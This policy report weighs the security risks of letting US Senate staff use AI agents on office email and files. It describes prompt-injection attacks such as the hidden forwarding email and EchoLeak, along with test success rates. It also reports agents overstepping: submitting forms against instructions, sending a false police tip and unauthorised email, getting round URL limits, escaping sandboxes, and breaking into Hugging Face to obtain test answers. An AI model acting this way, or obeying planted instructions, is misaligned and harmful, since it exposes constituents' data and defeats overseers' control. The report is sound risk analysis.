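ChatGPT Enterprise includes a feature called deep research, which can spend many minutes searching the web, reading pages and choosing new searches before it writes a report. It works like an agent because no person directs each step, but OpenAI lists it among ChatGPT's ordinary tools. Microsoft has a similar feature called Researcher, which it calls an agent. It brought Researcher to its government clouds this spring, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft expands Copilot agentic tools in government clouds* (2026).

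What a research feature can reach matters more than whether it is called a chat tool or an agent. If it only reads public web pages and changes nothing, the main risks are that the aide's question might reveal what the senator is planning and that the pages might contain misleading text. ChatGPT Enterprise can also connect to Outlook, SharePoint and Google Drive. A research feature with those connections could search office mail, which the Senate's access rule appears to exclude. It isn't publicly known whether the Senate has turned on deep research. Copilot Chat's web search was off by default when Microsoft released the product in its main government cloud.

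Copilot in Word is hard to classify as either a chat tool or an agent. Wilson calls Copilot in Word or Outlook an "embedded agent", which helps with one task at a time, needs a person at the keyboard for each step and generally stays inside the program. Autonomous agents, by her account, can take on a whole workflow while the user is away.

By her wider definition, the Senate may have already approved one kind of agent, Copilot's sidebar in Word and Excel. But the same newsletter reported in spring 2026 that no parliamentary institution, including the House and Senate, had formally approved agents for internal use. She presumably meant autonomous agents. A sidebar that rewrites a paragraph when an aide asks is much closer to a chat tool, since the aide directs each step.

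The data that the sidebar can use can depend on the license, though, and an aide might see almost no difference in the sidebar itself. Government customers can get a basic version in Word without paying for a Copilot license, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Chat in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, and OneNote for GCC-M* (2025). For customers in one of the more restricted government clouds, Microsoft describes a paid license that lets Copilot use an organization's work data as well as files that a user uploads.

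An agent confined to a folder of public documents may carry less risk than some chat tools. Suppose the 60 documents for the hearing are all published reports, and the aide runs Codex on that folder with network access, web search and connectors turned off. The agent could still misread a report or damage a copy, and one of the documents could contain hidden instructions. But the folder would contain very little worth stealing, and the agent's tools would give it no obvious way to send anything out. The text would still go to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs, so the aide would need to keep the senator's private plans out of the request.

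With this setup, the aide wouldn't have to upload or summarize the documents, and a person would still choose the emails. The Senate hasn't authorized Codex, so staff would still need at least a Tier 1 approval to use it this way for official work. A narrow permission like this would fit the vetting for specific uses that a Senate staffer described to McDaniel.

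## The security risks of letting an agent into Senate email and files

A Senate mailbox holds far more worth stealing than a folder of published reports. Aides negotiate draft bills by email, and committee investigators use it to collect evidence. Whistleblowers write in about their employers, and constituents describe their illnesses and debts. Leaking a whistleblower's name could end their career, a much greater harm than the week's advantage a lobbyist might gain from a leaked draft bill.

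In *Haiman Wong Senate Appropriations Committee Testimony on Enhancing Cybersecurity Support*, Schuman, Wong and Vitka called congressional aides "highly valuable targets" because they know about pending legislation, constituents' problems and political strategy. The testimony was about aides' personal phones and accounts, not AI, but an agent with an aide's permissions would give attackers another route to the same information.

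Giving an agent access to Senate email and files creates three risks. The company that runs the model could keep or disclose what it receives, an outsider could plant text that steers the agent, or the agent could go beyond its task without any attacker involved.

### "Constitutionally protected data"

The Rules Committee spokesperson told McDaniel that AI tools need checks to keep the Senate's "constitutionally protected data" secure, but didn't explain the phrase. It almost certainly refers to the Speech or Debate Clause in Article I of the Constitution, which says members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The clause keeps presidents and courts from using legal proceedings to punish or intimidate legislators.

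The Supreme Court has applied the Speech or Debate Clause to votes, committee reports and other legislative work as well as speeches. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), it extended the protection to aides for work that the clause would cover if the senator did it personally. The clause therefore probably protects an aide's notes for a committee investigation.

Much of a Senate mailbox probably falls outside the protection of the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause. In *United States v. Brewster* (1972), the Court treated errands for constituents as political work that the clause doesn't cover. A letter asking for help with a Medicare claim is likely to be unprotected for the same reason, however private it is. The federal Privacy Act binds executive agencies and not Congress, so constituents depend largely on the Senate's own rules to protect their privacy.

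The clause also doesn't protect against theft, such as a foreign intelligence service copying a draft bill, because it only covers questioning in court. The spokesperson's phrase therefore describes a legal privilege, while most of the danger from agents is that they could expose confidential information.

The privilege matters more when a company holds the material, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether the clause stops investigators from reading legislative papers or only from using them as evidence. The D.C. Circuit took the broader view in 2007, after FBI agents searched Representative William Jefferson's office and reviewed legislative papers before he could claim the privilege. The Ninth Circuit rejected that view in 2011. In 2015 the Third Circuit held, in a case about a warrant for Representative Chaka Fattah's personal Gmail account, that the clause limits the use of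 privileged documents as evidence but doesn't prevent the government from obtaining them. The Supreme Court hasn't resolved the disagreement.

Fattah's case is the closest of these to an AI company holding an aide's files. Google told Fattah about the warrant, so he could object. A senator can't claim a privilege over records without knowing that investigators have requested them from a company, and the company can't easily tell which of an aide's conversations are legislative. The Senate could require its AI suppliers to notify the senator's office before handing over records, and may already do so. No court seems to have decided how the clause applies to a chatbot's or an agent's stored history.

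### What the company keeps

Chat tools already carry all of the first risk, because the March approvals that FedScoop reported let staff enter official Senate data into them. That data goes to computers the Senate doesn't run, where a company might store it, a hacker might steal it, or a court might demand it.

An agent mainly increases the amount of data the company receives. For the hearing brief on rural hospitals, that might be hundreds of complete messages instead of about thirty edited ones.

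How long a company keeps the text depends on the product and sometimes on the model. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use it. Anthropic has since begun privately testing an arrangement in which it keeps none of the text and automated safety checks run on records stored in the customer's own systems, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026). This arrangement would suit the Senate much better if it became generally available.

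A court order can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version the Senate later approved.

Daniel Schuman told McDaniel tools that could exfiltrate data (move it out of the organization without authorization) are "a significant risk" for both chambers. He added that the same is true of email and Google documents. The comparison is reasonable for this first risk, because the Senate already relies on outside companies for office software, and one more supplier with a good contract may not change much. It is weaker for the other two risks, because an ordinary email program doesn't act on the messages it displays.

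### Hostile text in the inbox

Anyone who can email an office can attempt prompt injection on an agent that reads its mail. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives an example that could apply to a Senate office. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user and can send the same email to a thousand people.

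A theft like this requires an agent to have access to private data, exposure to content from people the office has no reason to trust, and a way to send information out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An agent that reads hostile text can't leak private data it doesn't have. If it has the data but can't send anything out, the text may make it write a strange summary, but the data stays where it is.

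A mailbox alone supplies all three, because it stores private messages, accepts mail from anyone, and can send mail. Senators can't just ignore email from strangers, since hearing from them is part of the job. The Senate screens its paper mail. According to Hemingway, its post office handled more than 4.1 million pieces from the Postal Service in fiscal year 2025, plus packages and internal mail, and sent 25 pieces to the Capitol Police for review. Hidden text in an email is much harder to spot than a suspicious envelope.

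Chat tools carry a smaller version of this risk. An aide might upload a report with hidden text that could lead the model to leave out a damaging finding or praise the wrong company. That would be bad in a hearing brief, but a chat tool without connectors has few ways to send the aide's other documents anywhere.

An AI tool that can read private information can leak it even without permission to send email. Researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed an example in June 2025, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An attacker could send the victim an email with hidden instructions, and the victim didn't have to open it. If the victim later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with private files, follow the instructions and put private information into a web address. The victim's software then contacted the address automatically,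 which delivered the information to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no customers harmed by it. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, but no theft using it is known. The flaw affected the paid version of Copilot, which searches an organization's mail and files, so the Senate's restriction on access would have blocked this route.

### How often the attacks work

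Models have become much harder to fool. The main evidence in the System Card comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it led to something harmful, such as stealing private data or moving money. Against Fable 5.1, a single attack succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, rising to 1.0 percent for an attacker with 15 attempts.

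With 15 attempts, attackers never succeeded when Fable 5.1 used ordinary software tools, but they succeeded 4.1 percent of the time when it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The first setup is the closest match to an agent with an email connector, so a Senate office that wanted an agent would be safer with a connector than with an agent that controls the whole desktop.

These results probably make the model look slightly more secure than it is. The attackers in the competitions hadn't practiced on Fable 5.1, because Anthropic leaves models that took part out of these results. A foreign intelligence service could buy a subscription and practice on the model for as long as it liked.

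In another test in the same document, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Without extra safeguards, the attacker beat Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic turned on a filter that checks incoming material for planted instructions, the share of successful attempts fell from 9.26 to 2.05 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real one wouldn't know the target's exact configuration and might get caught after repeated failures. Both points are fair, but an attacker can easily email a public official more than once.

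The most capable model isn't necessarily the safest. With the filter on, attacks on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 5 of the 40 scenarios when it could reason before acting.

In a more encouraging result, attackers succeeded in none of 129 scenarios against web-browsing agents running Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the attackers' true success rate could still be about 2 percent. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to the same article.

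In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which brings together test results for many companies' models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, failing within 15 attacks 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 failed within ten attempts about a third of the time, even though it did better than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests have changed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is clearly large.

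### What a small failure rate means over a year

Even if each hostile message is unlikely to succeed, the risk grows with the number of messages. Suppose, as an illustration, that an office's agent reads 200 hostile messages a year and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.999 to the 200th power, or about 82 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent. If each message has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of at least one success is about 87 percent.

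The figure of 200 is invented, as nobody has published a count of hostile messages aimed at AI agents in Senate offices. The 1 in 1,000 rate matches Fable 5.1's result for a single attack in Gray Swan's main test. Most hostile email would presumably be cruder than attacks chosen from a competition, though a few messages from a skilled attacker might be better.

The sum also assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently, which isn't quite right. Single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 63 percent. Some setups seem to resist nearly every attack, so repeated attempts help the attacker less than they would if attempts were independent.

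If all 100 senators' offices used the same agent under the same assumptions, the Senate should expect about 20 successful attacks a year. These would probably come in clusters, because an email that fools one office's agent has a good chance of fooling another's. An individual senator might reasonably accept a risk that the sergeant at arms, who is responsible for the whole network, would not.

A "success" here means that the model follows the planted instruction. Other software could still stop the message from leaving.

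### Agents that overstep with no attacker

An agent can take actions nobody requested even when it has read no hostile text. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models did this on real websites, including by submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

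In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted several times anyway, apparently because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Senate offices often contact agencies for constituents, and an aide might ask an agent to fill in an inquiry form but leave the submission to a person. If the agent submits it early, the agency receives the constituent's details, along with any mistakes the aide would have caught.

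The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July, while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The department marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. A false message from a Senate address would be much less likely to be marked as spam, and two months is a long time for an office not to know it had sent one.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 also included instances of the model sending email without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

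These reports describe individual examples, so an office can't use them to estimate how often its agent would overstep. A more systematic test suggests quick improvement. Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier models that it was in a test, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

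### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the usual safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server.

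The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) later counted about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July and access to five customer datasets. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. The news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later concluded the breach was as much an alignment failure, in which models pursue goals their makers didn't intend, as a security failure.

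The breach is better evidence about containment than about what Codex would do with a hearing brief, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed the protections that customers get. A capable model used the one gap in its isolation to get out, and its engineers hadn't known the gap was there.

Human error can have the same effect. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered three organizations' real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases in a review of more than 141,000 records, so they were rare. But most tests presumably gave Claude no chance to break into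 a real system, so this figure doesn't measure how often it would do so if it could.

The Senate's restriction on its own staff wouldn't protect it from someone else's agent. Hugging Face hadn't invited OpenAI's models in.

### What the safeguards prevent and what they cost

Narrow permissions are the most dependable protection, because they work even when an attacker has manipulated the model. An agent that can open only one folder can't leak files from the others. An agent with read-only access to mail can't send any, although EchoLeak showed that data can sometimes get out by other routes. Narrow permissions also make the agent miss things. If the agent writing the hearing brief had been confined to the report folder, it would not have found the hospital administrator's email.

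An office could split the work instead. One agent could sort incoming mail from strangers, with no access to anything else and no ability to send. Another could work on internal drafts and never see outside mail. This would prevent most thefts by email, but an aide would have to carry information between the two agents. An aide who passed along a hostile message would recreate the risk.

Giving an agent its own account, rather than an aide's, would also help. Hemingway testified that her office had installed monitoring tools on all Senate computers and servers, and that it searched Senate logs after attacks on other legislative branch organizations. If an agent uses an aide's account, her office may not be able to tell from those logs whether the aide or the agent opened a file.

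Requiring human approval of outgoing messages addresses both hostile text and overstepping by the agent. The software has to enforce it, since Haiku 4.5 had an instruction to stop and didn't. Approval also takes more time as the agent becomes more useful, and an aide who reads the first three drafts carefully may approve the fortieth without reading it. Approval is weakest when a message looks right but contains a detail that shouldn't leave the office. It also doesn't protect data that the model's provider has already received.

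Companies are trying to reduce this burden with automated checks. In Anthropic's products, one filter looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads and another can block dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. These checks are an improvement for routine work, but they replace a person's judgment with another model's, and the 18 scenarios in which attacks succeeded show that the first filter misses some of them.

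Cutting off an agent's internet access blocks many of the ways data can leave, though the agent could still send data out by email if it is allowed to send messages. It also couldn't look up a new hospital closure or check whether a bill has passed, so it would be poor at much of a legislative office's work. A partial limit keeps the agent more useful, but the agent may find ways around it. Anthropic had capped the length of web addresses in some of its tools, partly to prevent injection attacks, and several Claude models got around the cap with free link-shortening services. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls after the Hugging Face breach.

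On-site models, which Hemingway plans to evaluate, address the risk from the provider because they leave no outside copy of the text for a court to demand or a hacker to steal. When commercial models refused to analyze the attack that Hugging Face was investigating, the company ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own machines. This kept the stolen credentials in the logs on those machines. The Library of Congress wants its own platform for similar reasons. Robert Newlen, the acting librarian, asked for $5.4 million so that the library could use AI on confidential data in a controlled environment, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*.

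But an on-site model could make prompt injection worse. Most models that an organization can install itself are open-weight, and these have done badly in Gray Swan's tests. Within 15 attempts, attackers beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7 percent of the time, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. In the illustration above, an office would receive 15 hostile messages in about four weeks. The Senate could safely use such a model to summarize a whistleblower's file that an aide had picked out. But if the model were connected to the senator's inbox and allowed to reply, anyone who can send an email could try to extract the file, even though the AI company would have no access to it.

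## How congressional staff use AI in practice

Keeping agents out of Senate email reduces these risks only if staff follow the rule. For its August 2026 investigation, The Washington Post obtained internal policies from both chambers and interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. Most of the staffers said they didn't know the rules, and nobody the paper asked could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined a staffer for breaking them.

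Wilson told House appropriators that she had encountered the same confusion in every training session she had given on Capitol Hill. Her testimony also asked for $1 million for a new House office to train staff, which gave her a reason to emphasize the problem, but the Post's interviews are consistent with her account.

None of this shows how often staff break the rules. Two dozen people are a tiny share of the thousands who work in Congress, and staffers who will talk to a reporter about chatbots may well use them more than most. Discipline could also happen in private. The House's Chief Administrative Officer wouldn't comment on possible enforcement, and a spokesperson for the Senate sergeant at arms didn't respond. People familiar with House operations told the Post they knew of no enforcement action, but the paper reported no similar statement about the Senate.

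There may be no known cases because few people are looking for violations. According to the Post, catching them falls largely on staffers, who would have to report a colleague or themselves. One Republican press secretary who found an assistant using AI against their office's policy handled it in a "very robust conversation", which would not appear in a count of formal discipline.

### Examples from the House

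The most detailed examples come from the House, which allows Claude. In summer 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defense bill. Its summary began with a garbled line that included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Only that line showed outsiders that a staffer had pasted the chatbot's answer into the public record. Luna replied that most staff use AI, and the Post found that the staffer had broken no House rule.

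Other House staff set their own limits. Sydney Broome, the press secretary for Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana, asks Claude for the names and contact details of local reporters. She doesn't use it to write to them or to write anything in Fields's name. A former senior Republican House staffer described an office that subscribed to ChatGPT and Claude, where staff used them however they liked.

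Zachary Florman, communications director for Representative Laura Friedman of California, built a bot that watches two House websites and sends an alert when they announce bills for the floor. Florman can't code but told Roll Call that AI made the project fairly easy. The bot also summarizes each bill, gives arguments for and against it, and lists page numbers so users can check its output. He built it in his free time with a personal Gemini subscription, then turned it into a website after friends in other offices asked for access.

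Florman's bot is an example of how a personal account can help with congressional work without obviously putting anything confidential at risk, since the bills and the websites are public. But any office that relies on the alerts depends on a colleague's hobby project, which no security team seems to have reviewed.

### Examples from the Senate

Senate staff are clearly within the rules when they use an approved product, with data permitted in it, for a task their office's policy allows, such as drafting talking points in Copilot Chat. Using a personal account to work with published material probably doesn't break a Senate-wide rule either. Staff break a rule if they put Senate data into an unapproved product, or if they violate their office's policy, even with an approved tool.

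Senators themselves talk openly about using Claude, which the Senate hasn't approved. Bobic and Larreal (2026) reported in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* that over a dozen Democratic senators were experimenting with chatbots, most often Claude, in their daily lives and official work. Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, looked up wind and solar capacity figures with Claude on his phone during a hearing before questioning the energy secretary. Chris Murphy of Connecticut uses it to find the right phrase.

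King's question probably contained no Senate data, so the only likely harm seems to be a wrong figure. Murphy's use is harder to classify because a phrase might come from an unreleased speech. Brian Schatz of Hawaii used AI to analyze nonprofits' grant requests, which he reviews as a member of the Appropriations Committee. Those requests could well count as Senate data, but Bobic and Larreal don't say which product he used, and an authorized chatbot could do that analysis.

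Less has been reported about Senate staff. In April 2025, a Senate committee staffer told the Washington Examiner that they used ChatGPT to summarize 40- and 50-page agency reports, read the full report if something stood out, and never gave the chatbot anything sensitive. This was close to what the Senate's 2023 permission allowed.

Senator Moreno's "Albert" may or may not comply with the rules. McDaniel reported that Moreno described Albert as an AI staffer for research that would take a person a long time, and said his office uses it "quite a bit". Moreno's office hasn't said what kind of system Albert is. It might be ChatGPT Enterprise with a nickname and some saved instructions, which would be authorized. It might be an outside agent that only reads public web pages. If it is an outside system that holds the office's own documents, it would probably break the rules.

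He complained that the Senate won't let offices integrate outside systems, and he would have less to complain about if Albert could already read the office's email. Albert is therefore more likely to be a research tool with no connection to Senate systems, though this is a guess based on a few remarks to a technology show. McDaniel suggests that some offices "seem" to be moving ahead with advanced tools, but Albert is the only example in the story, and it may not be advanced.

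Senator Slotkin's office has gone further than most in checking how its staff use AI. Her policy forbids aides from having ChatGPT Enterprise write a finished floor speech, even though the sergeant at arms allows the tool. Slotkin told the Post that she didn't want to ban the newest tools, but also didn't want "absolute schlock" in her memos. She told Bobic and Larreal that each employee is personally responsible for the information they give her.

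The unannounced spot checks matter because so few people seem to look for violations. A check could probably turn up a speech with signs of AI writing or a chatbot open on an office computer, but it is much less likely to turn up a conversation on an aide's own phone. Slotkin's office hasn't published how many checks it has done or what they found.

### Surveys, detectors and spending records

The available measurements of AI use don't cleanly separate the Senate from other parts of government. Penta Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). The most common uses were background research (42 percent) and writing or editing documents (40 percent). The survey covers the administration and federal agencies as well as Congress, so the Senate's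 own figure could be quite different.

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker tried to measure AI use by running Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, on the Congressional Record (the official account of proceedings) and the text of every bill proposed since January 2023. Pangram classified 25 percent of the documents submitted to the Record in the latest three months as AI-generated. Use was higher in the House than in the Senate, even after he accounted for the House's younger members and the kinds of documents they submit.

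The headline figure mostly reflects ceremonial writing. Pangram classified about 26 percent of "extensions of remarks", written additions to the Record such as congratulations and tributes, as largely AI-written, but only about 3 percent of floor speeches. Counting speeches with some AI help almost doubles the apparent use. Using AI for ceremonial writing may change how staff spend their time, but it is little evidence of who is making policy. Decker found no sign that AI had changed the substance of bills or that members who used it proposed more of them. A commenter from POPVOX Foundation replied that bill counts don't measure oversight or help for constituents, where AI might make more difference.

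Decker describes Pangram as exceptionally accurate, but one reader doubted that any detector could avoid false positives. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1 percent of human writing, for example, those errors would explain about a third of the flagged floor speeches but only a small part of the flagged extensions. Decker's data starts just after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Running Pangram on the Record from before then would be a good check, because nearly everything it flagged would be a mistake.

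Decker also withdrew his finding that staffers took their AI habits with them when they changed offices. He found that his method hadn't accounted for the general rise in AI use over time, and the corrected analysis shows no evidence of the effect. The introduction to his post still states the original finding.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't show whether staff followed the rules, because a tribute written in Copilot and one written in a personal Claude account look the same in the Congressional Record. It would also miss work that never appears in the Record, such as summarizing a report or searching for a witness.

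POPVOX's *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending* found about $157,000 of House spending on identifiable AI tools between January 2025 and March 2026, of which about 72 percent went to OpenAI. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 3.5 times that of a year earlier. The total is still small, and the 1,140 entries average about $137 each, which looks more like individual subscriptions than large contracts.

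POPVOX found no explicit match for an AI company in the Senate's spending records, but its search seems to have missed most of the relevant spending. The Senate publishes its records as PDF files, which are harder to search. When POPVOX also looked for ordinary data and legislative-information vendors, it found $13,176 in two Senate entries over 18 months, against about $6.2 million in the House over 15 months. The Senate surely buys more of these services than that, so the search could easily have missed a few ChatGPT subscriptions as well.

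Even a better search would miss the AI use that matters most for security, because subscriptions that aides pay for themselves never appear in the records.

### How useful the tools are

Staff who use chatbots mostly say the tools save them time. Broome estimated the saving at three or four hours a week. The Senate committee staffer said ChatGPT could turn raw data into a clean table in 30 seconds, compared with 15 minutes by hand. These self-reported estimates may not count the time spent checking. Schatz told Bobic and Larreal that people make mistakes too, but that AI is "wrong more often".

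The most systematic test, by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), gave a much worse result. CRS, which does confidential, nonpartisan research for members, spent two years testing whether AI could summarize bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bills. Less than 3 percent of the summaries met CRS's standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Legis1, a political news and data service, put the number of summaries at 3,000, which would mean fewer than 90 passed.

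Public accounts of the hearing don't name the six models, but some are probably old. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* reported in March 2024 that CRS was developing five models for this purpose. If those five were among the six, most of the models tested used technology from around 2024.

An overall pass rate can also hide a big difference between models. If CRS produced 500 summaries with each of the six models, one model could pass 17 percent of the time and the other five never, and the overall rate would still be under 3 percent. Someone choosing a tool today would want to know the newest model's pass rate, which the published figure doesn't show.

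The standard for passing is also unclear. CRS judged summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, but it isn't publicly known whether most of them failed because they contained an invented provision or because of one clumsy sentence. There is also no published figure for how many first drafts by human analysts would pass. Bills often change existing laws by deleting and inserting a few words, so even a very capable model would struggle to write a good summary if it saw only the bill and not the law being changed.

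Wilson had criticized this approach in March. She argued that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", and that holding to it leaves expensive tools unused. CRS has a reasonable defense, because it publishes its summaries under its own name on Congress's public website, and readers trust them without checking. An aide deciding which of ten reports to read first can accept a rougher summary, so a tool that fails the CRS test could still be useful in a Senate office.

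The low pass rate matters for saving labor because CRS can't tell which summaries are good without having an analyst compare each one with its bill. Even if half of them passed, the analyst would still have to check them all. AI saves a lot of time only when checking and fixing a summary takes much less work than writing one.

The CRS result is very weak evidence about late 2026 systems. ChatGPT Enterprise now runs GPT-6 models, which are far more capable than anything available when the test began. CRS plans to evaluate ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot over 12 months in fiscal year 2027, according to Legis1. That evaluation should be much more informative if CRS publishes results for each product and records which version it used. It should also test agents that can look up the law a bill would change.

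In the meantime, CRS has turned to smaller tasks. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried said an AI tool could identify which bills are going to the floor, so that analysts know what to summarize first. Florman's bot already does something close to part of this on a personal subscription.

The Library of Congress, which runs CRS, has requested a secure $5.4 million AI platform where it could train models on legislative data, and it hopes the platform will reduce the backlog of summaries. Newlen, the acting librarian, told Senate appropriators that 12 people write the summaries and that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress, or well over 1,000 per writer, FedScoop reported.

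Senate offices could eventually use the platform too. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was interested in whether members could use it, and Newlen said the library would be willing to lead work on a platform for all of Congress. Wilson thinks the money would be wasted if the library keeps its accuracy standard and doesn't help staff adopt the tools. CRS's test partly supports her view, since a secure computer system doesn't make a model's summaries more accurate. Training a model on legislative data might improve them, but the library would have to show that the result is more accurate than a newer commercial model.

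### Whether the restriction moves use to personal accounts

Withholding agents could push staff toward tools that the Senate can't see. *An Artificially Intelligent Congress*, by the podcast hosts Charlie and SoRelle, describes Wilson's warning about "shadow AI users who don't know the rules". The Republican aide who put years of text messages into a personal Claude account shows how much information can leave an office without any connection to its systems. Claude updates that aide's database after each new conversation and runs the office's communications budget. But the aide may work in the House, and might have preferred a personal account whatever the rules were.

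Whether withholding an approved AI agent reduces risk depends on how many staff go around the rule by using personal agents, and how much risk each of them creates. Suppose 100 aides would use an approved agent if they had one. If an aide with a personal agent creates five times the risk of an aide with an approved one, withholding the approved agent increases total risk once more than 20 of them use personal agents. If a personal agent creates only half the risk, withholding the approved one reduces total risk even if all 100 go around the rule.

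It isn't clear whether a personal AI account or an approved agent is riskier. A personal account isn't covered by a Senate contract, and the sergeant at arms can't inspect it after something goes wrong. But it usually holds only what the aide copies into it, while an approved agent might search an entire mailbox and read hostile email from strangers.

The restriction probably reduces the risk from agents that can read and send office email. Few aides will copy thousands of messages by hand, and Moreno's complaint suggests that the barrier to connecting outside systems is real. The case for withholding an agent that only reads published reports is much weaker, because aides can already run one at home, and approving one for the office might bring some of that work back to accounts the Senate can monitor.

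The sergeant at arms already monitors Senate computers, so the office could compare visits to personal chatbot accounts before and after it handed out the ChatGPT and Gemini licenses. A sharp fall would suggest that staff switch when they get an approved version. Visits to Claude would be a useful comparison, because the Senate has no approved version of it. But staff might not switch. Only about half of the House's 6,000 Copilot licenses were in use when the Post reported on them.

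Computer logs would miss AI use on personal phones and home laptops, so the Senate would also need to survey its staff about which tools they use and what they put into them. The survey would have to be anonymous, because aides who break the rules have little reason to admit it to the office that writes them. A small trial would be better still. The sergeant at arms could give a narrow AI agent to a random half of the offices that volunteer, then ask staff in both halves the same questions a few months later.

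## Whether security explains the delay

The Senate could test a narrow agent without giving it access to anyone's mailbox, yet its staff still have no agents. The people McDaniel quoted disagree about why. The Rules Committee says security and contract checks must come first. Adam Kovacevich, of the industry group Chamber of Progress, thinks security is largely an excuse. Daniel Schuman, of the American Governance Institute, accepts that the risk is real but thinks the sergeant at arms has more to lose by approving a tool than by refusing it.

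### The three arguments

The committee argues that someone has to check each AI tool before staff use it, because Senate data needs strong protection and powerful tools could expose it. Hardly anyone disputes that the data needs protection, and the EchoLeak flaw and the prompt injection tests are good evidence that powerful tools could expose it. These points justify a check, but they don't explain why it should take long, or why checking an agent that can open only published reports should take as long as checking one that can send a senator's email.

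Kovacevich told McDaniel that Fortune 500 firms hold plenty of sensitive customer information and use "all these tools" successfully. If the Senate's data is no more sensitive than theirs and its enemies are no more dangerous, the Senate could use the tools too, so its real reason for objecting must be something other than security.

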